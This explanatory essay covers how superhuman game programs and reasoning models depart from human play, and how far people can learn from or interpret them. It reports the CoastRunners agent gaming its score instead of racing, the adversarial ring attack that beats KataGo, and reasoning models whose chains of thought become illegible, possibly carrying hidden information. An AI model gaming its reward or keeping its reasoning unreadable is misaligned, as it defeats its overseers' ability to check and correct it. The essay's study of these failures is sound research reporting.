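The researchers also examined the network's attention heads, the parts that control which information the network draws on at each step. Most had no clear meaning, but after the two armies had met and before either player had found the other's base, one head focused on the part of the map containing the enemy base 32% of the time, and on that part or a neighbouring one 79% of the time. Random guesses would have been correct 1.6% and 12% of the time. Human players also spend much of the game working out where the enemy base must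 be, so the program had apparently learned to track something that people already care about. Straka and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the head affects the program's moves.

### When the departure is a mistake

A program may also play differently from humans because its reward is slightly wrong. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI researchers trained a program to maximise its score, assuming that this would teach it to race. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. The strategy was easy to understand, and it differed from human play because the program was rewarded for hitting targets rather than for finishing the race.

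Training can also get stuck when the reward is correct. Straka's earlier Generals.io program was correctly rewarded based on whether it won or lost, but self-play always led it to the same extremely aggressive style. That style was good enough to reach the top 100 players. People who knew how to defend could beat it, though observers at that stage might have admired its aggression as inhuman. Attacking worked well enough that small changes away from it seemed to make results worse, so the program never found the slower and better plans.

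Researchers found an even stranger weakness in KataGo, an open-source Go program that has beaten top human players, by training a second program solely to beat it. *Champion Model Is No Go* describes an early version of the second program, which led KataGo to end the game too soon, as though KataGo had already won. Even a mediocre human player could have countered the attacker's moves. Some Go players dismissed the result as a technicality because it depended on the scoring rules.

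Wang, Gleave and colleagues then found an attack that does not depend on scoring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a group of the attacker's stones, then slowly encloses that ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a huge number of stones at once. A competent amateur would usually see the danger.

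A person can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. The Financial Times reported his victory in February 2023. The method was inhuman in the sense used here, because it came from a machine and no Go player had thought of using it, but Pelrine could still learn and explain it. The attack isn't a great Go strategy, though, because it works only against opponents that share KataGo's weakness.

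Self-play probably missed the weakness because both players had it. If neither side recognises that a ring is in danger, neither learns to attack one, and the losses that would correct the mistake rarely occur. If such a capture happened by chance once in ten million games, AlphaGo Zero's longer training run of 29 million games would have contained about three examples.

Repairs have been only partly successful. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three: training KataGo on positions that people had built to show the weakness, training it in repeated rounds against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of the repaired programs resisted the original attack, but none resisted attackers newly trained against them. Most of the successful new attacks were still versions of the ring.

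Niemeijer found few weaknesses he could use against Ataraxos, but he had only 20 games to look for them, far less practice than the program that beat KataGo had. Ataraxos may have no comparable flaw, but the match can't rule one out.

When a superhuman program plays a move that no expert can explain, its record is a good reason to suspect that the experts have missed something, but these failures show that the record isn't proof. KataGo's record was superb too, and its moves around a ring made no sense because they were bad.

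### Reasoning that people can't read

Language models offer a different test because they are first trained on human writing. During reinforcement learning, a reasoning model writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer that a computer can check. If the reward depends only on the answer, training does not directly encourage the model to keep its reasoning readable.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried a nearly pure form of reinforcement learning with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it described in January 2025. The company rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right place, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning also became hard to read, partly because the model mixed languages, often within a single solution.

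Mixed languages might have been a better way to think, or just a habit that training did nothing to stop. The way DeepSeek assigned credit makes the second explanation plausible. The model attempts the same problem several times, and attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Training then compares that reward with the group's average, $\bar r$, and divides by the spread of the rewards, $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

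If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and four of eight attempts are right, each right attempt gets $A = 1$ and each wrong one gets $A = -1$. Every word in an attempt gets the same credit, so a stray Chinese word in a correct English solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. If stray words are equally common in right and wrong attempts, the effects should cancel out on average. But training is finite, so some habits will spread by luck, and a reward based on answers won't remove harmless ones. Straka's Generals.io programs faced the same problem, since a winning game may contain many bad moves.

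To make the reasoning of its next model, DeepSeek-R1, easier to read, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. A 200-word solution with 30 words in another language would score 0.85. The company reported that this reward made performance slightly worse. In a later test on a smaller model, mathematics results stayed about the same and coding results were slightly worse.

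In this case, the gap between the best strategy that training found and a more readable one was small. But the extra reward covers only one part of readability, since nonsense in perfect English would earn the full reward. Mixed languages are also a mild obstacle, because a reader who knows both may be able to follow the argument.

Some models also use ordinary words in odd ways. In 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 model repeatedly used words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in its reasoning where their usual meanings didn't fit, so knowing English is little help in understanding them.

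Arun Jose studied the problem more broadly in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), which compared 14 reasoning models. Many produced passages that neither people nor other language models could follow, then gave a clear final answer. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make reasoning illegible, although outsiders can't easily tell which part of Anthropic's training prevented it.

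Jose also tested whether the unreadable passages help. When he made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%. But when he had models attempt the same questions repeatedly, the less readable attempts were no more likely to be right.

These results are compatible. Cutting out the unreadable passages may also remove useful intermediate results, and it leaves the model to continue from a text full of gaps, unlike anything in its training. So the large drop shows that the model used something in those passages, but not that it needed to write it so obscurely. The repeated attempts are better evidence on whether obscurity helps, because they leave each text whole, and they give no sign that it does. But they don't settle the question, because a model might become obscure mainly when an attempt is going badly, which could hide a real benefit.

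Jose suggests several explanations, including hidden information in the text and leftover words that training happened to reward but that don't help the model reach an answer. If the words are leftovers, developers should be able to remove them with little loss of performance, as DeepSeek did with most of the language mixing. Requiring readable reasoning would reduce performance more if the words are part of the calculation. Jose also found that the reasoning became less readable on harder questions, where readers are least able to check the answer without it.

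## Can people learn what superhuman systems have discovered?

People may be able to learn a strategy that no person would have found. Poker professionals understood Libratus's huge bets after losing to them, and Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo with a method that came from a machine. Both ideas can be explained in a sentence or two, but a superhuman program may use others that can't. Several research groups have studied how much people can learn from such programs, mostly in chess and Go.

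### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Teaching is easier when teacher and student already share some concepts. AlphaZero trained without human games, so it could have learned none of the concepts that chess players use. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for those concepts inside its network.

They used a method called probing. Take mobility, a measure of how freely a player's pieces can move. The researchers calculated its value in 100,000 positions from human games, and recorded the numbers that one layer of AlphaZero's network produced for each position. They then fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to predict mobility, and tested it on 30,000 new positions. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, and a formula free to combine all of them might work out the concept for itself, so a penalty kept most of the weights at zero.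 The score for a concept was

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat c)^2}{\sum (c - \bar c)^2},$$

where $c$ is the concept's true value, $\hat c$ the prediction and $\bar c$ the average value. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for the components of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and threats, and for 116 narrower concepts, such as forks and pins. They found many of them, which began to appear at around step 32,000 of a million training steps. For Stockfish's overall score of a position, which combines all its components, $r^2$ was above 0.75 in the middle of the network from step 64,000 onwards. AlphaZero's evaluations also came to imply roughly the piece values that beginners learn from a book.

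AlphaZero learned to evaluate material first, and king safety, threats and mobility later. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who worked on the study, reached a similar view without seeing these measurements, by looking at games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from step 16,000 lost because it misjudged what pieces were worth, while the one from step 32,000 evaluated material well but underestimated attacks on its king.

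The probes did badly on several concepts involving pawns, and a few scored close to zero throughout. The method may be to blame, since there are many pawns on the board and a formula limited to a few numbers may miss information spread over many squares. A high score also doesn't prove that the network uses a concept. The network may contain only something correlated with the concept, or it may contain the concept without using it to choose moves.

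McGrath and colleagues picked out the positions where the probes' predictions of Stockfish's score were furthest off. In twelve of them the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for such a capture because its search will play out the exchange. AlphaZero's network apparently had to account for it, so what might have looked like an alien judgement was one any club player would make.

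Not every habit of a superhuman program is a discovery. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs that differed only in their random starting points. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two of the runs settled on one reply for Black about nine times in ten, while the other two mostly chose a different one. Chess theorists consider the two replies about equally good, so a student who copied one run's preference would have picked up an accident of training.

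A more basic limitation of probing is that researchers can only look for concepts they already have. If AlphaZero has learned concepts that no player has thought of, they are in the part that the probes leave unexplained, mixed with noise.

### Looking for ideas that players lack

Schut and colleagues therefore looked for concepts without naming them first. They started from AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones for each position. They reasoned that if some idea explains the preference, the network's internal numbers should differ consistently between the preferred line and the worse ones.

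Let $z_t^+$ be the list of numbers in one layer after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the same list for a worse line. The researchers looked for a list of weights $v$, called a concept vector, that solves

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t.$$

The condition requires the weighted sum to be at least as high in the good line as in the bad one at every step. A list of zeros would satisfy this, so a solver also needs some positive margin. If the plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. $\|v\|_1$ is the total size of the weights, and making it small leaves most of them at zero, so each concept depends on only a few of the network's numbers. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on an answer that is better only than nearby ones.

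The positions came from games in which the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version chose different moves, so the concepts were ones it had learned late in training. Most of the vectors were still not useful. Some represented ideas players already know, and others applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues removed these with two filters.

One filter tested whether another program could learn a concept. The researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the pupil, choosing one that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the pupil on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A control copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

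The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games and from its activity on human games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. "Novel" has a narrow meaning here, because an idea that grandmasters know well but rarely get to play could pass.

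### Lessons for four grandmasters

The pupils were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the strongest players in the world. Each spent two hours at home on puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Nobody explained the concepts in words at any stage. The players then had an hour to study the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines, and two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts.

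An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments gave the wrong reason for it. Each grandmaster saw 36 or 48 puzzles, counting the ones that came back with AlphaZero's analysis, so each test had only 12 or 16. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
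| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four improved, though one did so by only one puzzle. Their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, chance would produce a difference that large only a few times in a hundred. But they weren't equally hard, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied.

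One of the puzzles shows what there was to learn. White has a bishop to develop, and the grandmaster put it on e3, its natural square. AlphaZero instead played it to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. This doesn't waste time, though it appears to, because each side has spent one extra move. The only difference is that Black's pawn now stands on h6.

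That pawn leaves Black's king slightly weaker. Several moves later, in one important line, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and continue developing. This sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but loses if it isn't. Players have long known how to provoke a pawn move with a bishop, but they would not normally do it to prepare a queen sacrifice that wins nothing immediately. The grandmaster saw the point after reading AlphaZero's lines. They found none of the four moves for this concept before the lesson and two afterwards.

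In Schut and colleagues' main example, AlphaZero goes against another of the players' instincts by retreating the queen to regroup on the far side of the board. The queen moves to c1 on its way to c4, and the rook, the other bishop and a central pawn follow up on that side. The grandmaster stayed on the side where White's pieces already looked active and captured with a rook, believing this was the only way for White to equalise.

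Not every lesson worked. Another concept involved taking space on the board instead of winning back a lost pawn. Before the lesson, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle but missed some of the ideas behind it. In a later puzzle, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because Black seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues think this concept may be harder or need more examples. They also noticed that players sometimes wrote down AlphaZero's move in the final test but chose another, so the players may have learned the idea without yet trusting it.

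The study has no control group of grandmasters, so the scores are hard to interpret. A player who sees a dozen AlphaZero solutions may conclude that the obvious attacking move is usually wrong and start looking for quiet ones. That would raise the score on almost any set of AlphaZero puzzles, even if the player hadn't grasped a particular concept. The researchers could have given some players a lesson on unrelated positions, much as they did with the pupil network.

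The concepts had also passed a test of teachability before any person saw them, so people's success in learning them doesn't show that all of AlphaZero's ideas are teachable. The 97.6% of candidates that dropped out don't show that some are unteachable, because many were probably familiar ideas or quirks of one position. AlphaZero may also have good ideas that this method can't find, such as concepts that depend on a more complicated combination of the network's numbers than a weighted sum.

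### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go provides a much larger but less controlled test. Professionals have been able to study superhuman programs since 2017, and their games are on record. David Silver recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that professionals adopted AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences, which became standard in top-level competition.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the change using more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move KataGo would have chosen. The quality of a decision was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. A player who had a 52% chance with KataGo's move and 49% with her own would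 score 97.

By this measure, the quality of professional play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The comparison allowed for differences between individual players, so the rise can't simply be due to stronger players replacing weaker ones.

Shin and colleagues also recorded when each game first departed from every earlier game in the collection. New moves should become harder to find as the record grows, and for decades the first new move did tend to come later in the game. After AlphaGo, it suddenly came earlier. The quality of these moves also changed. The table shows average move quality, in percentage points of winning chance, relative to ordinary moves before AlphaGo.

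| | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Departing from familiar sequences of moves used to hurt a player's chances, but afterwards it made almost no difference. An improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up, because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If only one player had improved, that player's estimated chance of winning would be about 18 percentage points higher by move 60.

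The numbers give less support to the title's claim that AI improved decisions *by* increasing novelty. Each game has only one first new move, and its improvement of 1.1 points makes up only about 3% of the total gain over 60 moves. Novelty could still matter indirectly, if a player who leaves known sequences of moves early thinks harder or reaches better positions later. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

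They put more work into testing whether the players had merely memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of all the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the quality of the rest still rose after 2016. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games are unlike any earlier game by move 21. It rose, too, for moves played just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's line, when a memorised sequence would no longer have helped. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if they had been played before AlphaGo, so that any moves professionals had copied from such games would no longer count as new. The increase in novelty hardly changed.

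These tests are good evidence that players didn't just memorise whole games, but weaker evidence that they didn't memorise parts of them. A professional can play a memorised sequence in one of the Go board's four corners even when the position as a whole is new, and some of the improvement may come from this. Choosing a sequence that suits the other three corners takes more than memory, but the judgement involved falls short of understanding why the sequence is good.

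Because KataGo is the judge, players who studied with programs like it would score better for adopting its mistakes as well as its good judgements. KataGo is so much stronger than people in most positions that the good judgements should account for most of the gain, but its weakness with ringed groups shows that its judgements can be wrong.

Besides its moves, a modern Go program can show the continuations it predicts and its estimate of each player's chances, so a professional can try her own move and see what is wrong with it. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, suggests that seeing this reasoning improves human decisions. The grandmasters in the chess study, by contrast, had a fixed printout of lines and an hour to read it, and Schut and colleagues think that letting players query AlphaZero might have taught them more.

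### Passing a discovery on

If only a few experts understand an idea and nobody else can learn it from them, it may disappear when they retire or when the program is no longer available. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary people could preserve a machine's discovery.

Their 1,155 participants played a game on a network of 12 points joined by links. Following a link won or lost a certain number of points, and each player made ten moves. A cautious player could collect 200 points a move, for a maximum of 2,000. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach a part of the network where every move was worth 400:

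$$3 \times (-50) + 7 \times 400 = 2{,}650.$$

People dislike taking losses, and few take three in a row. None of the 195 people in the first generation found the strategy. A small network trained by reinforcement learning found it in about five minutes, after first settling on the cautious strategy.

The researchers arranged the players into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. In half the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Later players saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched that player's moves on four networks without receiving any explanation. They knew some players might be machines but not which ones.

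In the populations that began with machines, 90% of the second generation chose a machine as their teacher. The strategy survived to the end in 9 of these 15 populations, three generations after people could last watch a machine. In the other six, people learned it and then lost it. Only one of the 15 all-human populations found it.

The survivors had learned a general principle. Every network was new, so copying a particular route would not have worked, and in each later generation between 30% and 50% of the players in the machine populations wrote that they were deliberately accepting losses. Nobody passed these notes on, so the players had worked out the principle from watching. But the machine populations' lead over the all-human ones shrank from about 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the fifth.

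Groups can preserve an idea that individuals often fail to learn. Suppose a learner has a 40% chance of picking up the strategy from someone who uses it. If each person taught only one pupil, the strategy would survive four lessons less than 3% of the time. If eight learners all watched someone who uses it, they would all fail to learn it less than 2% of the time. Even if only one player in a generation of eight has the strategy, and each learner has a five in eight chance of seeing that player's score, the next generation would all fail to learn it only about 10% of the time.

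This depends on learners being able to tell who is worth copying. In a computer simulation of the experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues found that adding machines no longer helped if learners picked their teachers at random. Learners in the experiment could choose easily because the game displayed everyone's score. Identifying the best teacher would be much harder for an investment strategy whose results take ten years to arrive.

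The researchers also had to choose the strategy carefully. In pilot experiments, people found some strategies without help, while others required long and precise sequences of actions that people couldn't learn or pass on. "Accept small losses early" falls between these two kinds. The final experiment therefore shows that people can preserve some strategies they don't find themselves. It doesn't show how many of a superhuman system's strategies are like that, because the researchers built the game around one.

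### Rules short enough for the poker table

A strategy that is too complicated to learn may have a simpler version that keeps most of its value. Poker is a good place to look for one, because the professionals who lost to Libratus could not copy its mix of bet sizes, and the strongest programs store their strategies as enormous files of numbers.

In *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies* (2017), Sam Ganzfried and Farzana Yusuf solved a large number of simplified poker games, which differed in how likely the players were to hold each hand. They then applied machine learning to the solutions to look for rules that would also work in games outside the training data. They concluded that several of the resulting rules were new and that people could easily use them.

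Such a rule might be based on the bluffing formula from the previous section. A player could limit herself to three bet sizes and remember what fraction of her bets can be bluffs at each size: a quarter when she bets half the pot, a third when she bets the whole pot, and two-fifths when she bets twice the pot. She would lose some of the flexibility that made Libratus hard to play against, but she could use the rule at the table. Testing the rule by Michie's standard would mean teaching it to one group of players and seeing whether they won more than a group without it.

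### What people recover

In the network game, a person who learns the principle can do about as well as the machine, because applying it takes only ten simple choices. In chess and Go, no study has shown people closing the gap with machines in playing strength. After their lesson, the four grandmasters still missed 28 of the 52 puzzles, with an average of ten minutes or less per puzzle. The Go study found that professionals' moves had improved, but it did not test whether they now score better against a program.

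Some of the ways AlphaZero plays differently from people aren't worth learning. In one drawn position, AlphaZero, playing Black, forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster called this the wrong move in practice, because Black could have kept playing without risk and waited for a human opponent to make a mistake. AlphaZero had trained only against itself, so nothing in its training favored draws that were harder for the opponent to hold.

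A larger part of the difference is calculation, which can't be taught. A grandmaster can learn to ask whether a pawn on h6 would make a queen sacrifice possible, but she still has to work out whether the sacrifice is sound in the position in front of her, with the clock running. AlphaZero ran up to 10,000 simulations for each puzzle to produce the lines that the grandmasters studied.

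## Are narrow systems easier to understand than general ones?

A strategy found by calculation can be beyond human understanding even when people know exactly how the machine calculates. Chess endgame tables are the clearest example. When only a few pieces are left, a computer can work out the best move in every possible position and store the results. Each table covers one ending of one game, has no neural network, and lets a programmer look up anything in it. If narrow systems are easier to understand than general ones, these tables should be the easiest of all.

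### Perfect play from a table

In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs presented a program that played king and queen against king and rook. Michie (1985), in *Human Window on the World*, explains that Thompson had no complete set of rules for this ending, so he made the machine work out what to do in all four million positions. It worked backwards:

1. Label a position 0 if White, who has the queen, has just given checkmate.
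2. Label a position 1 if White can move from it to a position labelled 0.
3. Label a position 2 if every move open to Black leads to a position labelled 1.
4. Continue in the same way until no more positions qualify. White can't force a win from any that remain.

The label $d(p)$ counts the moves left until mate, including both sides' moves:

$$d(p) = \begin{cases} 1 + \min_q d(q) & \text{if White is to move} \\ 1 + \max_q d(q) & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

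Here $q$ is any position one move away. White moves to the position with the lowest label and Black to the one with the highest. During a game, the program only has to look up the labels.

Strong players expected to beat it. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* reports that several at a tournament in New Jersey called the ending quite easy and then repeatedly failed to win it. One was Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion. A player can claim a draw if each side makes 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and in 1978 Browne failed to win within that limit. *Mark Rubery Chess* reports that Browne came better prepared to a rematch and won the rook on move 50, the last one allowed.

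Perfect play never needs more than 31 moves to win the rook, so Browne took at least 19 more than necessary. He had learned to win the ending, but not to play it perfectly. DavidMMIX, in *Browne v Belle*, explains the last 16 moves of the win as repeated zugzwang, in which a player would be fine if he could pass, but any move damages his position. Every grandmaster knows that idea, but Browne had to learn how to use it in this ending, against a defence that no human opponent had ever put up.

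Other endings have proved harder. John Roycroft, the founder of the endgame magazine *EG*, spent years on king and two bishops against king and knight. In 1972 he showed that White can drive Black out of a defensive position that theorists had hoped was a fortress, but he thought Black could probably set it up again in another corner. Thompson's machine later showed that White wins apart from some short exceptions, as *EG* reported, and that the win can take 66 moves without a capture.

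The table gave Roycroft the answer without a method. In the 1980s Michie and his colleagues tried to turn the table into knowledge that a person could use, with Roycroft as their expert student, but he only partly mastered the ending. The grandmaster John Nunn had more success. In three books from 1992 to 1995, he used Thompson's tables to analyse more than twenty endings and pick out patterns that players could remember, such as a "third-rank defence" for the side with the rook.

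In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a six-piece chess win in which White needs 243 moves to force a favourable capture. Researchers in Moscow later found a seven-piece win that takes 549 moves to reach mate. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster would be no better at Stiller's endings than someone who had learned the game the day before.

If a student asks why White should play a particular move in such an ending, the complete answer is that it leads to mate in, say, 212 more moves and every other move takes longer. She can confirm this from the table, and she can study the whole mechanism in an afternoon. But the answer doesn't help her choose a move in the next position, so she has to consult the table again.

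### The human window

In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) notes that researchers usually ask whether learning makes a machine's information more accurate, more plentiful or cheaper to deliver. He adds that the user should also be able to understand this information.

His idea of a "human window" explains why people can't follow some correct programs. A program can store more so that it calculates less. Thompson's table is at one extreme, with an enormous memory and almost no calculation. Memorising its four million positions, at one a minute for eight hours a day, would take a person about 23 years. A program at the other extreme stores only the rules of chess, which fit on a page, and searches every line to the end. If each side had ten moves to choose from at every turn, looking 30 moves ahead for both sides would mean considering $10^{60}$ lines.

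People can use only programs between these extremes, with a modest number of rules and a little calculation at each move. Browne's method against the rook was of this kind. He knew roughly where he wanted the pieces and worked out the next few moves at the board.

Some tasks may have no good program short enough for a person to learn. Suppose a set of rules gives the best move in 95% of Thompson's four million positions, leaving 200,000 exceptions. A player can ignore the exceptions if following the rules there only delays White's win by a few moves, but if it throws the win away, she has to memorise them or find more rules. The two-bishop endgame may be one where the exceptions lose the win, although nobody has proved that a short set of rules is impossible.

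Narrowness doesn't guarantee that people can understand a system's strategy. Narrowness limits what the strategy is for, but whether people can understand it depends on how short a usable description of the strategy can be.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A neural network can't store every position, so it has to learn regularities. It might contain something closer to a method than Thompson's table does. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design, has been useful to researchers looking for such a method.

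Leela normally combines a network with search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. They wanted to know whether the network only reacts to patterns on the current board or also represents future moves.

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Leela's network receives only the first position. If it looks ahead, its internal numbers should contain information about h4 before White has moved. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which makes this possible to test.

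The researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the numbers for a single square from the changed version into the original and measured how much less likely the correct move became. They used log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct move. In one of the later layers, interfering with the square where White's second move would land lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average. A move at 50% would drop to 13%. Apart from the square of White's first move and the one the researchers had changed, even the most important other square in each puzzle had a much smaller effect, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%.

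Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that often carries information from the later square back to the earlier one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, changing a single number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, was enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. They also trained a simple probe to predict White's second move from the network's numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

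This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in those puzzles. However, the researchers chose the 22,500 puzzles from a collection of 900,000 because Leela solved them and a weaker network didn't. They don't know how often look-ahead matters in ordinary positions, and they couldn't describe the exact algorithm. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines, though this varies a lot from one position to another.

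Finding the look-ahead is also not enough to predict the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the numbers in each layer into move probabilities, as though the network had stopped there. They found thousands of puzzles, including some simple checkmates, in which the right move had the highest probability in an earlier layer but not in the last one. The look-ahead worked in these "forgotten puzzles" much as it does in the ones Leela solves.

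The later layers were overriding it because they gave more weight to safe play. In 68% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's final choice was a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let it solve 519 that it had previously missed, but it also got 129 wrong that it had previously solved.

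Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a demanding standard for understanding a network: people should be able to use what they know about its mechanism to predict its behaviour, even on new inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The first studies of Leela didn't meet the predictive part. Someone who found the mating line inside the network and predicted that Leela would play it would have been wrong on every forgotten puzzle. Sandmann and colleagues achieved a practical goal by repairing most of these failures, but they still can't say exactly how the network implements its preference for safety.

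The explanation for Leela's failure is also familiar from human chess. Coaches often see students notice a sacrifice, lose their nerve and play something solid instead. The failure looked strange from outside, but people can understand its cause.

### A planner whose plans researchers can read

The Japanese puzzle game Sokoban has provided a more complete example. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse but can't pull them, so a careless push may leave a box stuck in a corner permanently.

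A network trained by reinforcement learning can solve many of these puzzles without a separate search program. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) suspected that it was planning internally. They trained simple probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes from boxes to targets.

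As the network computed, pieces of a plan grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network dropped some routes that turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues also altered plans inside the network and found that its behaviour changed accordingly, so the arrows were not just a by-product.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went further with a similar network and found the routes without probes. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for each square. Some channels stand for directions. A high number for a square in a "right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the player will push it right.

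The network's weights extend a route square by square. If the route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can replace it. When there are two routes for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what different channels had stored from earlier steps:

| Channels erased | Drop in the share of levels solved |
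|---|---|
| All 59 that represent routes | 57.6% |
| 37 of those 59, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 that don't represent routes | 10.5% |

The researchers also changed the route channels for boxes and the player to try to make the network take a different action from the one it was about to take, and this worked 88% of the time. When they made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a level 40 squares wide, although it had trained only on boards 10 squares wide. They couldn't have made that change without understanding something about how the network's plans work.

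Even so, they call their account partial. They couldn't find a meaning for 21 of the 96 channels, and erasing the non-route channels did some damage. The percentages don't measure how much of the behaviour is explained, because the channels interact and some matter far more than others.

The network may be readable mostly because it is small, its channels line up with the squares of the board, and programmers already knew how to search from both ends of a problem. Having only one task may have little to do with it. A huge network that played only Sokoban could be much harder to read, particularly if it had found a better method that nobody had thought of.

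Even a tiny network with a trivial task can find an unexpected method. Sharkey and colleagues mention one that learned modular addition, which is what people do when they add hours on a clock. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. A person adds nine and five and takes away twelve. The network instead learned to treat numbers as angles and combine them with trigonometry, using relations such as

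$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The method works because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started, just as an hour hand returns to its starting position after twelve hours. Researchers understood this only after examining the network's internal computations. A student who knows trigonometry can follow the explanation but would probably never have guessed it from the network's correct answers.

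### Systems that people built to be readable

Developers can choose a form that people already know how to read, instead of trying to interpret a finished network. In a decision tree, each branch depends on a test of one quantity, such as whether a ball is above the paddle. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman point out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (2026) that people can trace every decision from the first test to the last, but that trees become unwieldy when a problem has many features.

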